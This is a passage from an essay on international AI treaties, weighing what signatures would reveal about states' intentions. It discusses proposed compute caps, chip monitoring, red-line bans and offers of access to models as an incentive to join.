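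Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. States would also have to register and monitor any group of more than 16 high-end chips, and stop some kinds of research.

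An American or Chinese signature on that treaty would be striking evidence, because each country would have to give up work it is doing now while its rival watched. Smaller states would give up less, though even a university cluster would need monitoring. But under the model of entry costs, nobody joins a treaty that demands too much, and this proposal almost certainly does at present. Its designers accept that the political will does not yet exist. As long as every state with a large AI industry refuses to sign, the refusals do not distinguish careful governments from reckless ones any better than the endorsements at Bletchley did.

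Red lines, which ban only particular uses or abilities, would be easier to accept. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable ones by the end of 2026, and with less than four weeks left they have not. How informative a signature would be depends on what the treaty bans. Nearly every state would sign a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, since hardly any wants to do that. A ban on systems that can improve themselves without human control would constrain the leading developers, so a signature from their governments would reveal more. Such a ban would also be harder to define and check.

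Access to technology might persuade reluctant states to join a safety treaty. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. If Washington offered that access in return for joining, a signature would predict compliance less well, as with any reward for signing, unless Washington could withdraw the access later. It could run the models on servers it controls and cut off any state that refused an inspection. The threat of losing access would matter little to China, which has capable models of its own.
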